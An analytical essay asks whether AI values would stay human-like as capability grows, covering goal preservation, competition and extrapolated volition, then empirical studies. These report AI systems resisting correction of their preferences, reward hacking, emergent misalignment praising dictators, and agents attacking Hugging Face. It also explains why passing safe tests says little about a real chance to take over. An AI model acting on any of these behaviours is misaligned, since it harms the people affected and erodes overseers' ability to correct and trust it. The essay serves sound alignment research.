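A capable AI with a definite goal and plenty of time would probably keep that goal as it grew more capable. It would have good reason to protect the goal and would probably be better than people at doing so. It could keep a perfect copy of its original self for comparison, and refuse to build a successor until it was confident of the result. The argument is weaker for an AI with several competing aims, because it may have no definite original to protect. It is also weaker for an AI with rivals, which may have to build a successor before it is confident of the result.

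### Selection among competing systems

Competition can change which values are common even if every individual system keeps its own. Suppose two kinds of AI start with equal resources and earn 10 per cent a year. One kind reinvests all its earnings. The other spends a tenth of them on looking after people, so its resources grow by 9 per cent a year. After 100 years the second kind has 29 per cent of their combined resources, and after 500 years it has 1 per cent.

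A patient AI with a generous final goal could reinvest everything for 500 years and start giving only afterwards. It would grow as fast as its selfish rivals in the meantime, so competition would not remove that goal, but it would not help anyone who needed care during those 500 years. The argument that competition removes generous goals also assumes that the competition continues. A lasting agreement or one system's complete victory would end it and preserve whatever values the survivors had at the time.

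Other people hope that competition would favour human-like values. They argue that boredom evolved because it was useful, so a mind that was happy to repeat itself would lose to more curious ones. Yudkowsky replies in *Value is Fragile* that human boredom is just one mechanism that evolution happened to produce, and that most machines would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. With ten methods to choose from and 1,000 days of work, a machine might try each for two days and use the best for the remaining 980. It would outperform a bored human colleague without wanting novelty.

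### Would human values pass the same test?

People's values face similar pressures. De Blanc remarks that humans go through ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how people deal with them. If people became vastly more knowledgeable and powerful, we might not recognise what they wanted.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes extended human values as the goal of a friendly superintelligence. According to LessWrong's summary of the same name, the AI would do what people want rather than what they tell it to do. It would predict what we would wish for if we had more knowledge and quicker minds, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge.

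One difficulty is that there are many ways to know more and think longer, and they can lead to different values. A woman torn between farming and politics might come to find politics shallow if she spent her first extra century on a farm, or farming dull if she spent it in parliament. Either future self would be well informed and sure that she had developed in the right direction. A moral realist could say that one of them is closer to the truth. If there are no moral truths, somebody has to choose which path counts, and asking the woman to choose relies on the preferences that learning and reflection were supposed to improve. A self that knew everything relevant might also need a mind so much larger than hers that she could not follow its reasons.

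Different people might not converge either. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that human value has several dimensions, and that losing even one of them can make the future worthless. A mind like ours but without boredom might repeat a single ideal experience forever. A mind that enjoyed the feeling of discovery, without caring whether it had discovered anything, might have that feeling forever and learn nothing. But Carlsmith observes that some of his friends think a future of endlessly repeated bliss would be fine, and others would accept a future of ideal experiences in a simulation. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they would be like an AI that wants only to make paperclips.

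Carlsmith gives other examples of people who agree about ordinary situations but would disagree in extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on a lot, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. He also quotes Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a route through the city centre before ending on opposite sides of the map. Almost every moral system condemns stealing from the poor, because people developed all of them to fit the same familiar cases.

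How much this matters depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Suppose there are 20 independent questions of value, and on each of them 90 per cent of people would settle on the same answer after reflection. Two random people would agree on any one question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but on all 20 with probability

0.82<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2%

If a single disagreement makes a future worthless, nearly everyone's ideal future is worthless to nearly everyone else, but if agreement on 15 of the 20 is enough, most pairs of people could live happily in each other's ideal futures. Carlsmith calls the hope that people would converge closely "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". He also points out that people change a little whenever they read a book or fall in love, so a person who consistently applied the strictest standard could not trust even her own future self with power.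 Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks that plenty of people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. That is a reason to doubt the strictest standard for AIs too, although two people have much more in common than a person and an AI.

*On the fragility of values* offers a different reason for doubt. An AI that had all the human values plus some other goal could still produce a good world. Let the human part of its utility be 10√x, where x is the share of resources that it spends on people, from 0 to 100, and let it also gain 1 for each unit it spends on paperclips. It would do best with x = 25, which gives people half the value they could possibly have:

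- All on people: 10 × √100 = 100
- A quarter on people: 10 × √25 + 75 = 125
- All on paperclips: 100

Adding a goal may therefore do much less harm than leaving one out, but this depends on how the goals are weighted. If each unit devoted to paperclips were worth 100 instead of 1, people would get practically nothing. Another participant in the discussion adds that something can be plentiful without anyone aiming for it, as carbon dioxide is today. That is true of by-products, but nobody has shown that happiness would be a by-product of making paperclips.

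### What would count as human-like?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomes the thought of a galaxy full of strange beings with aims and pleasures he could never understand, and says that this is what the future looks like "if things go right". He fears a dull future rather than an unfamiliar one. By his own description, even the good future may hold alien values, but in his view it would still be human because those values descend from ours.

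The phrase "human-like under extreme capability" therefore covers at least three standards, and a future can meet one without meeting the others:

| Possible future | Do its values match those of people today? | Could people today see the point of them? | Did they develop from human values in ways people would endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI enforces the values of today's majority for ever | Yes | Yes | No, because it stops them from developing |
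| Our distant descendants pursue goods that we have no words for | No | No | Possibly |
| An AI keeps everyone sedated and content | No | Yes | No |
| An AI turns everything into paperclips | No | No | No |

Human values have already changed in milder ways. Much of what people in a modern city care about would baffle a medieval monk, and some of it would horrify him. Most of those people would call the change progress, but they judge it by the values it gave them. An AI that perfectly preserved the monk's values would have prevented this change. But if the AI instead allowed any change that people later approved of, it could have sedated the monk and his neighbours, as long as they were grateful afterwards.

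## What do the values measured in present models show?

Most of the arguments so far concern machines that nobody has built. Present language models are far less capable than a superintelligence, but researchers can ask them what they prefer, retrain them, let them talk to each other and study their mistakes. If models absorb human values from human text, or if more capable systems tend towards the same goals, present models might already show signs of it.

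### From choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences consistent enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked a model each question ten times. They also reversed the order of the options, because some models answer "A" when they have no clear preference and others answer "B".

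To turn the answers into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies a little each time, following a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>², the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that the fall in poverty has an average utility of 2 and the kayak 1, and that both have a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts all the averages and variances to find the predictions that best fit the model's answers. If the answers followed no consistent pattern, no set of averages and variances would predict the model's choices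 in pairs left out of the fitting.

The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x, as with Taylor's fruit trader. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, since 2 of the 8 possible sets of answers form a circle, but the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. They also came closer than smaller models to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

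Consistency is little evidence that a model's values are human, because a paperclip maximiser would also be perfectly consistent. The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable, even across different model families, which could be a sign of goal convergence. Mazeika and colleagues suspect it happened because developers pretrain their models on much the same text. If so, more capable models would agree more because they learn that text better, and models trained on different text might agree on different values. All 23 models had learned from human writing, so the experiment can't show how intelligence would affect the values of a machine that had not.

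### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Some of the preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues gave models choices between different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted the utility of saving N lives in each country to the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first country is worth ten in the second, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. By this method, the values measured in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, make one Japanese life worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life worth roughly ten Christian lives. They also rank GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

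People understand favouritism and selfishness, but they would struggle to see why anyone should value Japanese lives at exactly this premium. The result is a little like Hume's example of someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, because it gives a familiar concern a strange weight.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the favouritism came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, where every answer favoured one side, it again preferred some countries to others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question and do not reveal stable preferences.

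This is good evidence against reporting the exchange rates as GPT-4o's considered view of human worth, but it is less clear that the favouritism was only an artefact. A model with no preference would presumably answer at random or always pick the same letter, and averaging over both orders of the options turns either habit into a 50–50 split. GPT-4o's forced answers instead leaned consistently towards certain countries. An exchange rate of ten to one also implies that the model would save one Japanese person rather than five Americans, which goes beyond breaking a tie. (Khan and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates, so their test does not directly contradict that figure.) Perhaps training had given the model both associations that favoured some countries and a rule that all lives are equal, and the wording of the question determined which one shaped its answer.

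Khan and colleagues found similar instability. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models and made changes that should not matter, such as listing the options from "Not at all important" to "Very important" instead of the reverse. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the populations of 15 countries. Asking a model to give its reasons before rating job applications also changed some of its ratings.

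Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes in much the same order when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or rephrased them. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can reliably prefer saving a child to receiving a kayak and still give unstable answers when two options are close.

### Does a preference survive a change of task?

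Two studies from June 2026 repeated this kind of test on newer models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sometimes asked the question on its own and sometimes asked a model to make the same choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

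A model's preferences can be highly consistent within one task and still change in the next. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same between tasks, but the exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of 2.47. A rate of ten lives to one in a news article might become 25 to one, or four to one, in a school essay. A separate test had models rank countries on qualities such as "vibes" and how interesting their culture was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task. Its ranking changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, compared with 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

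One weakness of this evidence is that a script for a video blogger has to contain what the blogger might say. A human ghostwriter would also express different preferences in different scripts without changing her own, and a better model might vary more simply because it is better at writing scripts. But if nobody can tell when a model is expressing its own preferences, it is hard to treat any of these answers as a report of its final goals.

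A direct way to test whether a preference matters is to see whether a model will work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so the finding that models choose coherently holds up well on newer models.

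Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. Sometimes this was an outcome the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also tried several other ways of changing the quality of the work:

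| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is no different from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The last figure also makes it unlikely that the models ignored the prize as fictional, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

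This counts strongly against treating every measured preference as a goal. A person who wanted one charity to get the money would probably try harder for it, although a conscientious translator might do her best whoever benefited. Preferences may still affect some of what models do. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals. The drop in quality for harmful causes suggests that an aversion developers deliberately train can affect a model's work, even if an accidental ranking of countries does not.

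### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Developers can also change a model's values without meaning to. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

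The educational examples also contained insecure code but didn't produce the hostility, so the code alone can't explain it. A teacher may have a good reason to show a student flawed code, but someone who gives it to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious. The models may have learned what kind of assistant would do that, and then answered other questions as that assistant would. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a character from those a model has already learned to simulate.

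A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gives further support. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions, linked to *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). They could remove it by first training the model on documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, so the misalignment seems to have depended on the model associating the two. They also found that standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

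If the bad character came mainly from stories about evil machines, better stories might prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different mixtures of text, some of which had made the models better behaved to begin with. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. One answer recommended a course of action as "the fastest way to ensure a unified world without conflict or dissent" and compared it to the rule of strong regimes. Another told the user to forget boring ideas such as saving for months. The models could have learned to give both kinds of answer from text about human tyrants and swindlers, without any stories about evil machines.

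Other researchers doubt that the models acquire a character at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked at how the original model represented the harmful training examples and the later test questions. The closer a question was to the centre of the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order of the answers perfectly. A model that had taken on a villainous character would presumably give evil answers on most subjects, including those far from its training examples. Li and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the format of the training data and differed fundamentally from a change of persona.

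Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found another inconsistency, between how models behave and how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but still identified themselves as aligned AI systems. People also do harm while thinking well of themselves, but a model may have learned its conduct and its self-description separately, so that training can change one without changing the other.

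Whichever explanation is right, the answers express motives that people understand, such as the wish to crush dissent or get rich quickly, though most people reject them. The way models come to give these answers is much stranger, because writing sloppy code does not lead human programmers to admire dictators. The tests may exaggerate how human the models' faults are, because researchers who score answers for evilness are looking for faults they already know. If fine-tuning had also given a model an alien preference, such as a liking for answers with a prime number of words, nobody would have noticed.

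### What Claude talks about to itself

Anthropic published an odder observation in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model. When two copies of the model talked to each other with no particular task, they tended to drift into what the card calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. The copies thanked each other profusely, spoke of spiritual unity and exchanged emojis. *Primers • Claude 4*, a technical summary, says this happened in 90 to 100 per cent of open-ended conversations. In a transcript reproduced in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a discussion of possible explanations, the copies end by sending each other little more than "Silence" and "Perfect stillness".

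A conversation can end up somewhere without either speaker aiming for it, so this is not necessarily an early case of an AI that settles into contentment once it is free to do as it likes. Each copy's reply becomes part of what the other copy responds to, so a small tendency can build up, much as sound does when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. If each reply were 10 per cent warmer than the one before, nobody would notice in a single exchange with a user, but after 30 replies the conversation would be about 17 times as warm (1.1<sup>30</sup>).

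The set-up also gave the copies nothing else to do. If bliss were a final goal, we would expect a model to seek it even when that meant giving up something else, for example by abandoning a user's bug report to talk about oneness. Drifting towards bliss in an idle conversation is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's tests of which tasks the model preferred are more informative, because they gave it an alternative. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, the model rated 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks as worse than opting out.

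Asking the model whether it enjoys the state would not help much either. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on the card for a later Claude model, argues that the later model appears to have learned to give approved answers about itself. A model could also describe bliss as joyful because people describe it that way.

The pattern may be fading. *Section 5*, a summary of the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports less spiritual behaviour than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That result comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, so it may not show how two copies would talk if left alone. If the pattern does weaken from one model to the next, it is more likely to be a habit that training can change than a goal that models converge on as they become more intelligent.

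Nobody expected two chatbots to talk this way, but they were imitating a human source that most people could recognise. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer remarks that the conversations sound a lot like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

The studies so far ask what models value. It is also possible that models don't pursue anything steadily enough for the question to have a clear answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of capable models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a mess. They used a standard way of dividing up errors:

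Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ among themselves. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call *error-incoherence*. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10 and each of three systems answers it four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
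| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 6, 6, 10, 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The first system makes the same mistake every time, as a system with a wrong goal might. The last is wrong every time too, but its answers average out to the right one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but a model's longer attempts at the same question also varied more than its shorter ones. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with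 a settled goal of survival.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

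Critics soon objected to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the study and its publicity shift between the word's technical and everyday senses. A model can become more incoherent in the technical sense while becoming more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The larger model's answers vary half as much, and its total error is 3 rather than 10, but its error-incoherence is 67 per cent rather than 40.

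*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. I think the choice of tasks is the larger problem, since nearly all of them had a right answer that the models had been trained to find.

The tasks used by Hägele and colleagues can show that a model's errors are incoherent, but not what goals it would pursue. They acknowledge that the tasks gave the models no badly specified objective. When developers do reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. Their blog post on the study states the main result more strongly, contrasting incoherence with "systematic misalignment", which the tasks were poorly suited to detect.

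Engineers can also reduce variance without changing bias by averaging several answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If a system has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8, variance makes up 80 per cent of its error. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and leaves the squared bias at 2, so bias makes up 80 per cent of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. It can still check a plan many times before acting on it, which would leave it mainly with systematic errors.

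According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their test was scored.

### From these models to a superintelligence

Some of these results change with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. They also found that larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their own preferences, which looks like an early form of goal-content integrity. They add that this does not mean present models actively resist such changes. Anyone who extends the first trend to superintelligence should also extend the second, and the result would be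 a system that opposed gaining power by coercion but was unwilling to have its preferences corrected.

There are good reasons not to extend either. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability mostly by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with a maximum score of 100 per cent. A good present model and a superintelligence could both score close to that, so the graph can't show how far apart they are in capability. The 23 models are also far from independent evidence, because many belong to the same families and most learned from similar text. A superintelligence might be built by a different method, or trained with so much reinforcement learning that little of the human-like character survived.

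The evidence shows more clearly that training can change the values of a system of a given ability. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, using a method meant to preserve its other abilities. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Emergent misalignment shows that training can also move a model away from human values. At this level of ability, then, what a model knows does not determine what it prefers, much as the orthogonality thesis predicts. But a small model that answers questions has had little chance to reflect on its preferences, so the result doesn't show whether a far more capable mind would keep the values its developers gave it.

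Good behaviour in tests is hard to extrapolate for a different reason. Suppose an AI faces 3,000 test situations and never does anything dangerous. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each time, it would pass all the tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999<sup>3,000</sup>), so its developers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. An AI that went on to make a million similar decisions could still act dangerously hundreds of times. The calculation also holds only if the later situations resemble the tests. No safe test can include the real opportunity to take over that Carlsmith discusses, so passing any number of safe tests would not show what an AI would do with one.
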